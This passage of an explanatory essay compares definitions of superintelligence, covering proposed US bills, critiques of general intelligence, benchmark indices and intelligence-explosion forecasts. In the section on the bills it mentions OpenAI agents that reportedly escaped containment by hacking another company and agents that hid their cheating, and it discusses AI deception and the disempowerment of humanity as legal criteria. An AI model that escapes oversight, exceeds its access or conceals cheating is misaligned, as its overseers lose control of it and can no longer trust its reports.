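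For ASI, the group adds a margin. At almost every cognitive task, an ASI must be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional. The group measures these gaps in standard deviations, a unit of how widely a population spreads around its average. If $s$ is the number of standard deviations above the median professional, the requirement is

$$s_{\text{ASI}} - s_{\text{best}} = 2\,(s_{\text{best}} - 0), \quad\text{so}\quad s_{\text{ASI}} = 3\,s_{\text{best}}$$

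If the best person at some task is one in 3.5 million, they are five standard deviations above the median of a normal distribution, and an ASI would have to be fifteen above it. Only about one person in 10<sup>50</sup> would reach that level by chance, so the forecasters imagine an unlimited supply of people from parallel Earths. They also imagine that everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had trained for the profession, so that the standard does not depend on who enters it.

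This is the only definition here that puts a number on "greatly exceeds", but the number does not make it testable, because nobody has seen a person fifteen standard deviations above the median or knows what such a person could do. The forecasters can still use the figure in a model that extrapolates from the range of ability people show. If Fable 5.2 fails TED-AI, it also fails this definition.

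### A threshold for a petition

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's 2014 definition and has the same gaps. The letter does not define "significantly", and "all humans" could mean each person separately or humanity working together, though Fable 5.2 does not meet the definition on either reading.

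The letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026), which would halt the construction of new AI data centers, quotes this demand and lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters. Signatories can agree that something far beyond human ability is dangerous without agreeing on exactly where it begins, but a ban that courts enforce has to define that point.

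### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following traits, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" in pursuit of broad objectives.
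- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behavior.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

Little depends on this broad definition, because the U.S. Senate bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy rather than ban superintelligence. The program would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and would suggest responses, including nationalization. Developers who used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a system would have to take part, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

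On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a planned bill that would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a superintelligent system. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any such system that existed.

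Under both S. 2938 and this summary, a system can be superintelligent if it equals people across enough tasks, even if it isn't better than them at any. Most researchers would call such a system AGI, and it falls far short of Bostrom's standard of "greatly exceeds".

The threshold may have risen slightly since. On the day of the announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* already described the targets as systems that "surpass human intelligence". Sanders and Casar introduced the bill on September 23. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the published text as covering a system that "beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks". Cappelletti and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both write "exceeds".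 If these paraphrases are accurate, matching human performance is no longer enough, but exceeding it by any margin still is. The change from "a broad range" to "most" probably matters more. A model that excelled at programming, mathematics, translation and legal research would cover a broad range of tasks, but perhaps not most.

The practical argument for a low bar is that a law that applied only once a system far exceeded all of humanity might come too late for anyone to enforce it. But a low bar may also prohibit systems that people want. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". A system that matched medical researchers, however, might well match people in many other fields too.

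#### Would the bills cover Fable 5.2?

Fable 5.2 arguably meets the definition in the September 3 summary, because it can match an ordinary adult at a broad range of cognitive tasks and the summary does not set a higher standard. If "human" means an expert in each field, it is less clear whether Fable 5.2 qualifies. Neither S. 2938 nor the summary specifies which kind of human is meant. This vagueness is a serious defect in a criminal law, since US courts can strike one down if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids.

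The introduced version doesn't settle the question, because someone would have to count domains to establish "most". S. 2938 has the same problem and two others. Recent agents work alone for long periods, which is evidence of the first trait. For the third, the OpenAI agents that escaped containment got around human control, but they did so by hacking another company, and Axios does not describe them changing their own functions. But S. 2938 requires only that a system could "potentially exhibit" the ability to do so, and a prosecutor or regulator could argue that any model able to write AI software meets that requirement.

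The disempowerment test does not measure general intelligence. A system could qualify despite being mediocre at most things if it were good enough at, say, designing and spreading pathogens. Nobody can safely test this ability directly, so regulators would have to infer it from weaker evidence. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), the evaluation group METR tentatively agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July, mainly because their abilities were limited. Fable 5.2 is newer, but it probably fails this test too.

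Other parts of the bill could affect current models more than its definition of superintelligence does. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Stan instead describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new department to watch. If the capacity to deceive is enough for a ban, the ban would seem to cover the OpenAI agents that hid their cheating, even though they are not superintelligent.

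The bill would also immediately pause work on systems whose training takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938. Developers can count operations before they finish building a system, but they can't measure human-level performance that early. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 had passed 10<sup>25</sup> in 2023, so the pause would almost certainly cover models like Fable 5.2. But the number of operations is only a proxy for ability. As algorithms improve, developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and a fixed threshold will miss it. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new threshold, which Congress would then have to approve.

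Neither bill is close to becoming law. Cappelletti thinks the Sanders-Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. President Trump has used "superintelligence" without any threshold. Roll Call quotes him as preferring it as a name for AI in general, because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake".

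The table compares the definitions and gives the result for Fable 5.2 under each.

| Definition | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin over humans | Testability | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 5, "superhuman" | Every human | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | No agreed list of tasks | Fails |
| Ten-domain AGI score of 100% | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive domains | None | Possible now, by hand | Undecided |
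| SAR | A research team as good as its best member | AI research and coding | None | Possible inside an AI company | Probably fails |
| TED-AI | Top human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | None | Possible in principle, at great cost | Probably fails |
| ASI milestone | The best humans | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | Precise, but nobody can measure it | Probably fails |
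| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" better | No test | Fails |
| S. 2938 | Humans, unspecified | Most domains or tasks, plus autonomy and potential self-modification | None | Depends on how officials read it | Undecided |
| Ban Act, September 3 summary | Humans, unspecified | A broad range of domains or tasks, or the ability to disempower humanity | None | Depends on how officials read it | Arguably meets it |
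| Ban Act as introduced, according to press reports | Humans, unspecified | Most domains or tasks, or the ability to destroy or disempower humanity | Any | Depends on how officials read it | Undecided |

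## The case that superintelligence is not a coherent concept

The definitions compared so far put the threshold in different places, but they all assume that it makes sense to call a machine more intelligent than every human. Some researchers reject this assumption or think it concerns the wrong quantity. Most of them write about AGI and mention superintelligence only in passing. Their objections still matter here because people typically explain superintelligence as more of the general intelligence that humans have, as Erler and Müller (2023) observe in *AI AS IA*. If "general intelligence" has no clear meaning, then superintelligence defined this way has no clear meaning either.

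### Human intelligence is specialized

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence", a remark quoted in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, develop the idea. Extended from AGI to ASI, their argument is:

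1. A general intelligence would have to do well, or learn to do well, at any task whatever.
2. Humans do well only at a narrow range of tasks, mainly ones that mattered for survival.
3. Human intelligence is therefore not general, and an AI that matches it would not be general either.
4. No system with finite resources could be good at every possible task.
5. "General intelligence" therefore refers either to something that isn't general or to something that cannot exist, and "far more general intelligence than humans have" is no clearer.

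Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. Programs that are fairly easy to write play far better than he does, so he is good at chess only by human standards. The AI researcher François Chollet gives other examples in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). People are good at finding a short route through a handful of towns, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest computer methods.

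DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This answer seems right, and Hassabis's standard also can't help define superintelligence, because an ordinary person with unlimited time and paper would meet it.

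But Bostrom's definition doesn't require humans to be general. A machine could greatly exceed people in virtually all the domains that interest them even if those domains are a tiny part of what is possible. Carlsen's case supports the idea of superintelligence, since it shows how far a machine can surpass the best human. Goldfeder and colleagues propose aiming instead for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, as well as learn useful tasks that humans can't. This is close to ASI but emphasizes how quickly a system learns. They don't define which tasks are useful, which is a familiar gap.

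### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

The claim that no system could be good at everything rests partly on a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good solution by testing candidates one at a time. For any two such algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$ that never test the same candidate twice,

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

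Here $f$ is a problem, which assigns a score to each of a finite number of candidates, and $d_m$ is the list of scores that the algorithm finds in $m$ tests. The sum counts every possible problem equally. Averaged over all problems, every algorithm does exactly as well as random search.

For example, suppose three boxes each contain either a prize or nothing, and someone may open two. There are eight possible arrangements. Every strategy finds at least one prize in six of them, because knowing what is in one box doesn't help predict what is in the others. But if the first two boxes always match, only four arrangements remain. Opening the first and third boxes then finds a prize in three of the four, while opening the first and second finds a prize in only two.

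The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions about its problems, and that no system can be the best at everything. This is consistent with one system beating another at every task people care about. As *On the Measure of Intelligence* points out, the tasks that matter in our universe are not an even sample of all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to find. A superintelligence would need assumptions that suit this world, just as people do.

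Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system that divides its capacity among many tasks will tend to lose to a specialist, so they would use one AI to fold proteins and another to fold laundry. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. Large language models are an important case, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that models trained only to predict text overtook specialized programs at many language tasks. A general system could also run the specialist program when it needed to fold a protein.

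### Skill and the ability to learn

Chollet thinks the usual definitions measure the wrong thing. In outline:

1. People who play chess well had to learn it, using an ability that lets them learn many other things. Their skill is therefore evidence of intelligence.
2. A machine can get the same skill from knowledge that its developers build in, or from almost unlimited practice, without being able to learn anything else.
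3. A list of a machine's accomplishments, however long, therefore does not measure its intelligence.
4. Intelligence is the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for.

OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

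This is an objection to how people measure superintelligence. Chollet allows that machines could exceed human intelligence in his sense, since there is no reason to assume that humans learn as efficiently as possible. His approach led to the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which pose unfamiliar puzzles that people find easy. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal.

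In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, Astra had reached 99.9% in a setup that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A change to the scoring explains little of the rise, since ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes its effect as marginal.

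Astra's result greatly weakens the claim that AI needs enormous amounts of practice to acquire each skill. It doesn't show that Astra is the more efficient learner overall, because the count of actions excludes what the model learned in training. In a 2019 paper, Chollet warned against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, since the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

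Intelligence is also probably more than efficient learning, as *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) notes. An AI that learned every human profession very inefficiently would score badly on Chollet's measure but could still replace the people in those professions. Its inefficiency would matter more in research, because it couldn't learn from thousands of examples of a discovery nobody has made yet.

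### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, shift attention from intelligence to power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligence matters because of what it might do to the world.
2. What an agent can do to the world depends on its power.
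3. Human power has grown enormously through tools, knowledge and institutions, while human brains have hardly changed.
4. Ranking minds by intelligence is therefore a poor guide to what they could do, and the useful comparison is between AI and people who have AI and other tools.

Whether a system counts as superintelligent can depend on which tools the people it is compared with may use. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which on the usual view helps people multiply without improving their mathematical ability. The improvement would show only if the person were tested with the calculator. DeepMind addresses this by giving the experts in its threshold the technology of 2010. Most of the other definitions don't specify which tools people may use.

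The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, since a mediocre head of state has far more power than a brilliant adviser whom nobody consults. *From AGI to ASI* similarly notes that the effects of AI will depend on its interfaces with the world and on legal limits. But people invented their tools and institutions by thinking, so a system that was much better at inventing might also acquire power, unless others denied it the money, materials or permission it needed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore shows that defining superintelligence cannot settle how much impact it would have, but not that the concept is incoherent. They also have views on how fast society would adopt such a system, which is a separate question.

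### A goal without an agreed meaning

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to what the word does to the field:

1. A research goal should be specific enough for people to judge progress toward it and decide whether it is worthwhile.
2. Definitions of AGI conflict, partly because they reflect different values.
3. The shared name hides these conflicts. It also encourages vague scientific claims and lets a few companies set goals that affect everyone.
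4. Researchers should therefore replace AGI with many specific goals, and involve more people in choosing them.

OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It reportedly agreed with Microsoft that it would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could meet the public definition without meeting the private one if competition kept prices low.

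One response to this objection is to write a better definition, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule out that this would work, but they doubt that careful wording can remove the cultural associations of "intelligence".

Their argument is good advice about research goals but a weak case against the concept. They compare AGI with privacy and fairness, which are also contested, and think that disagreement about such ideas can be useful. Legislatures still pass privacy laws by stating what each law covers. Claims about superintelligence likewise need to state which definition they use, since Fable 5.2 arguably meets one of the definitions in the previous section and clearly fails others.

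### Do test scores form a single scale?

One number can summarize a set of abilities fairly well if they tend to rise and fall together, as they do in people. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Psychologists study this with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden quantities that could explain the correlations. A single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human test results, and psychologists call the underlying factor *g*.

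Chollet compares *g* with physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, but a very fit person couldn't survive on Venus. Like the ten cognitive domains, *g* reflects how abilities vary among people, and they may vary differently among machines.

AI scores correlate even more strongly. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks across the 96 model configurations with complete scores. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac also found a general factor across 591 models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explained 75% of the variation across 156 models.

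Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Zhu cites one that found three and another that found eight, and attributes much of the difference to the rules researchers use to decide how many to keep. The number also depends on the choice of tests, because a set of similar benchmarks will produce one factor even if models have many separate abilities.

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that mixes old and new models will show high correlations. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives the same caution. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the largest factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to tell whether the true drop was large or zero.

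It is also unclear what causes the general factor. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" explanation, in which one underlying ability improves everything, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. A second, weaker pattern in the scores, which Epoch called "Claudiness", is a clue in favor of the contingent explanation. Claude models did well at acting as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, a high overall score is poor evidence that a model can do a task it was not trained to do.

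### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Fable 5.2 scored 174, assumes a single scale. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and can compare models that took different ones, much as an examiner can compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

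$C$ is the model's capability, or index value. $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and a model with $C = D$ should score 50%. The slope $\alpha$ determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch's software estimates all three from the available results, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index value of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

In Epoch's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. By the same formula, the rise in the record from 169 to 174 would add about four percentage points on WeirdML (87% to 91%) but only half a point on ARC-AGI (99.3% to 99.8%). Because gains shrink as scores approach 100%, the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

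The index ranks models more reliably than it measures the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that these distances come from the assumed shape of the curve, and that other curves fit about as well. It compares the index with IQ, on which a person who scores 150 is not 50% smarter than one who scores 100. No number of points on the index therefore corresponds to "greatly exceeds".

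### Jaggedness

A single scale fails more clearly when it includes people as well as models. In the formula, a test-taker with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. But most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. The formula can't produce both results if each test-taker has a single value of $C$.

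*A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) therefore estimates four abilities separately. It placed the best models at the end of August 2026 above every human group in scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks, and below experts at abstract puzzles. These positions are approximate because the data were sparse and four of the ten runs placed some human groups differently. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the gap in puzzles is closing fast.

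This unevenness, or jaggedness, also appears within a single test. When ARC Prize let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score on ARC-AGI-3 fell from 99.9% to 62.7%. At low reasoning effort it scored 17.5%, half its score with no reasoning. Yet *From AGI to ASI* reports that OpenAI's systems have found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them.

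### Beating the best humans at every item on a list

People could define superintelligence without a single scale by agreeing on a list of tasks and calling a system superintelligent if it does better than the best human at each one. The invented example below uses scores out of 100.

| | Proofs | Drug design | Negotiation | Average | Average if negotiation counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
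| Best human at each task | 90 | 85 | 70 | 81.7 | 78.8 |
| System X | 95 | 92 | 60 | 82.3 | 76.8 |
| System Y | 96 | 91 | 75 | 87.3 | 84.3 |

Whether System X is ahead of the humans depends on how much negotiation counts, but System Y is ahead under any non-negative weights. System Y's lead doesn't require abilities to be related to one another, so neither jaggedness nor a dispute about the number of factors affects it.

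ARC-AGI-3 shows how hard the rule would be to apply. Humans can solve every level, so a system can beat them only on some other measure, such as the number of actions taken. Astra did worse than the median human on that measure on some levels, and the best human is a much higher standard. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as its baseline, but switched to the median because one lucky run could set the standard. Any rule based on the best human has this problem unless people repeat the task enough times to separate skill from luck.

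Requiring success at every item is also very strict, because failing a single odd task could disqualify a system that outperformed humanity at everything else. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, but the result then depends on how the list is divided into items, which implicitly weights the subjects. A system that succeeds in nine subjects out of ten passes 90% of the list. If someone splits each of those nine subjects into eleven items, the same system passes 99%.

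The list also doesn't define how large a margin counts as "far exceeds". Some tasks have natural units for measuring an advantage, as when a system finishes in a tenth of the time or with half as many actions. But nobody can say whether halving the actions in a game is a larger advantage than scoring 13 points higher on a science exam. "Far exceeds" can therefore have a clear meaning for particular tasks, but not for intelligence as a whole.

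A definition of this kind does not depend on humans or machines being general, so LeCun's objection does not apply to it. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply either, because people choose the tasks and the list is finite. Chollet's objection still applies in part, since developers could train a system on a published list. Testers could reduce this problem by writing new tasks after the system was finished and including some that require it to learn an unfamiliar skill.

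Narayanan and Kapoor's point still applies in full. A system could rank first on every item and still have no money, laboratory or legal authority, and a person using other AI tools might match it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' objection now applies to the choice of list. Nurses, judges and software engineers would probably choose different tasks, and a system might meet the engineers' standard years before it met the nurses'.

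## The case that superintelligence will arrive within a few years

People who expect superintelligence soon usually expect AI to become excellent at AI research and then develop the remaining abilities itself, without developers having to add them one by one. In their account, AI first takes over coding at an AI company, then the choice of experiments, and then all of the research. Because these AI researchers are programs, the company can run many of them at high speed. They expect progress that would have taken years to then take months, and the resulting systems to soon exceed human experts in every field.

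This is Good's intelligence explosion with a more specific starting point, and it quickly gained supporters in November 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes how many people reconsidered their predicted dates after METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.

### From mathematics to AI research

Early in 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). His main evidence is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026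 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours.

Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that AI has mostly been proving things, and that there is little evidence it can ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so one new concept can be worth more to them than many settled conjectures. An AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which it can test by experiment.

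Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. He reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields might have been enough, and current AI has plenty of both. But Douglas already knows which ideas worked. A researcher in 2015 would have had many promising combinations to try and limited chips to try them on, and choosing well among them is a separate skill.

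Cindy Wu, who replied to Patel on X, raised a different problem. Before an AI can improve a measure of progress, someone has to define one that captures what people want and that the AI cannot game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also describes a study, which he helped fund, of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated better synthetic text, which required expertise only in machine learning. This is reasonable evidence about the first phase of training, in which models learn to predict text. In later phases, models practice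 tasks that someone must set and grade, and some of these, such as negotiation, are much harder to grade than a proof.

Patel argues that progress in AI research will carry over to other fields because learning methods are general. Researchers built the transformer to translate languages, but it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding, and people now use those models in many fields. Patel expects automated researchers to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. He admits that GPT-6, which can solve a famous open problem, can't edit his videos. Another advance of that size might close such gaps, but the last one didn't, so the step from AI research to other fields is the least certain part of his argument.

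### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The AI Futures Project has turned the argument into a quantitative model. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. The inputs include the leading company's chips for training and for experiments, its human staff and the work that AI does. Each forecaster enters a range for every uncertain quantity, and the software simulates many possible futures. The project acknowledges that data support only some of these ranges and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

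The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can take over a company's programming. The original version of the model, from December 2025, estimates when this will happen using METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters extend the trend in time horizons until it reaches the level they think an Automated Coder would need.

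Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, first guessed that it would have to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He cut this to one year in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shape of the trend matters even more. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the forecasters assume that each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last. When Kokotajlo tried an ordinary exponential trend in December 2025, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved back five years, to 2034.

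The August 2026 version adds two other ways to date the same milestone. One extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. By Kokotajlo's estimates, this speed-up must rise from 2x to 20x. The speed-up minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which gives May 2028. The other method extrapolates revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index, to the level the forecasters think a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

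All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but the same person guessed the endpoint for each one. The AI Futures Project also grants that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that fit their existing views.

The second stage, which leads to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), depends on research taste. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still has a fixed number of chips to run them on, so faster coding helps less and less. Better taste lets the company learn more from each experiment. Lifland, another of the forecasters, estimates that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as a median one. How soon AI closes that gap depends on how good its taste is when the Automated Coder arrives and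 how quickly that taste improves. Kokotajlo estimates a rate of improvement about 30% higher than Lifland's. The forecasters based their early estimates on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other measures, but taste may not follow the same pattern.

In the third stage, AI researchers improve their own successors. The model assumes that the value of taste keeps multiplying beyond the human range. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher, an AI nine standard deviations above would get 3.7<sup>3</sup>, or about 50 times as much. This can't be checked, because no human researcher is that far above the median. Some simulations go from a SAR to ASI within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more chips.

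The model also has to convert skill at AI research into skill at everything else, which top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and ASI require. The AI Futures Project calls this conversion "very rough". The model is therefore much better suited to forecasting automated AI research than superintelligence, although it gives dates for both.

### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A simpler model shows what decides between an explosion and a fizzle. Let $S$ be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a company gets from a given set of chips, and let $I$ be all the research input so far. Choose units in which both start at 1, and suppose that

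$$S = I^{\,r}$$

The exponent $r$, the returns to research, is the number of times $S$ doubles for each doubling of $I$. If $r$ is 1, doubling the total research doubles the efficiency. A lower $r$ means ideas get harder to find more quickly.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the rate at which research accumulates is proportional to $S$:

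$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kS$$

Here $k$ is a constant. To double $S$, the company must multiply $I$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of $S$ therefore needs $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before, but it also has twice as many researchers to do it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

If $r$ is above 1, this factor is below 1 and each doubling takes less time than the last, while an $r$ below 1 makes each doubling take longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and covers ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

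| | $r$ = 1.2 | $r$ = 1 | $r$ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.89 | 1 | 1.35 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 7.2 years |
| Total time for ten doublings | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

With $r$ = 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about four and a half years. No set of chips can do an infinite amount of work, so the formula must stop applying before then, though it doesn't show when. With $r$ = 0.7, the software keeps improving, but after the first few doublings it improves too slowly to seem like an explosion.

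The value of $r$ is hard to measure because researchers have only imperfect measures of how much work went into past improvements and how large those improvements were. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* presents estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and they fall on both sides of 1. The difference between three years and 27 depends on $r$, and current estimates are too imprecise to show which is closer.

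### Limits on computing power

The simple loop counts researchers and ignores the chips they need for experiments. Software can double while the number of chips stays the same, and then twice as many AI researchers must share the same machines. Suppose that doubling the researchers without adding chips raises useful research by a factor of $2^a$, where $a$ is between 0 and 1. The length of each doubling then changes by

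$$2^{\,1/r-a}$$

If $a$ is 1, extra researchers are as useful as before and the formula doesn't change. If $a$ is, for illustration, 0.5, a loop with $r$ = 1.2 has a factor of 1.26, so it fades, whereas under the earlier formula it sped up. It would need an $r$ above 2 to speed up.

A shortage of chips might do less damage than this. Lifland notes that a company with a vast supply of AI labor could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Its AI researchers could also learn more from each experiment if they became better at choosing which ones to run, an effect that is central to the AI Futures Model. In that model, growth in computing power for experiments can slow as companies run short of chips, investment or energy.

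With these limits included, the December 2025 version did not predict an explosion in its median case. Under Lifland's settings, when only taste could improve, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last, which would correspond to an $r$ of about 0.8 in the simple formula. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. In the others, growth in the number of chips could still carry a company to ASI, but more slowly. After adjusting for factors outside the model, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three years.

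The model assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, but Lifland suspects that a shortage of good data would delay the early milestones. It also omits AI's effect on chip design, chip factories and the wider economy, which could speed up the later stages. Until August 2026 it did not simulate the training run a company needs before benefiting from better algorithms, and adding this made the final stage somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, worries about steps in real research that have to happen one after another, so he set a minimum of six months between an Automated Coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations.

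### *AI 2027* and the forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project became known for a detailed scenario that predates this model, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In it, an imaginary company called OpenBrain automates coding and reaches superintelligence in 2027. The story has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down. *AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, and it uses concrete numbers so that people can check it against events.

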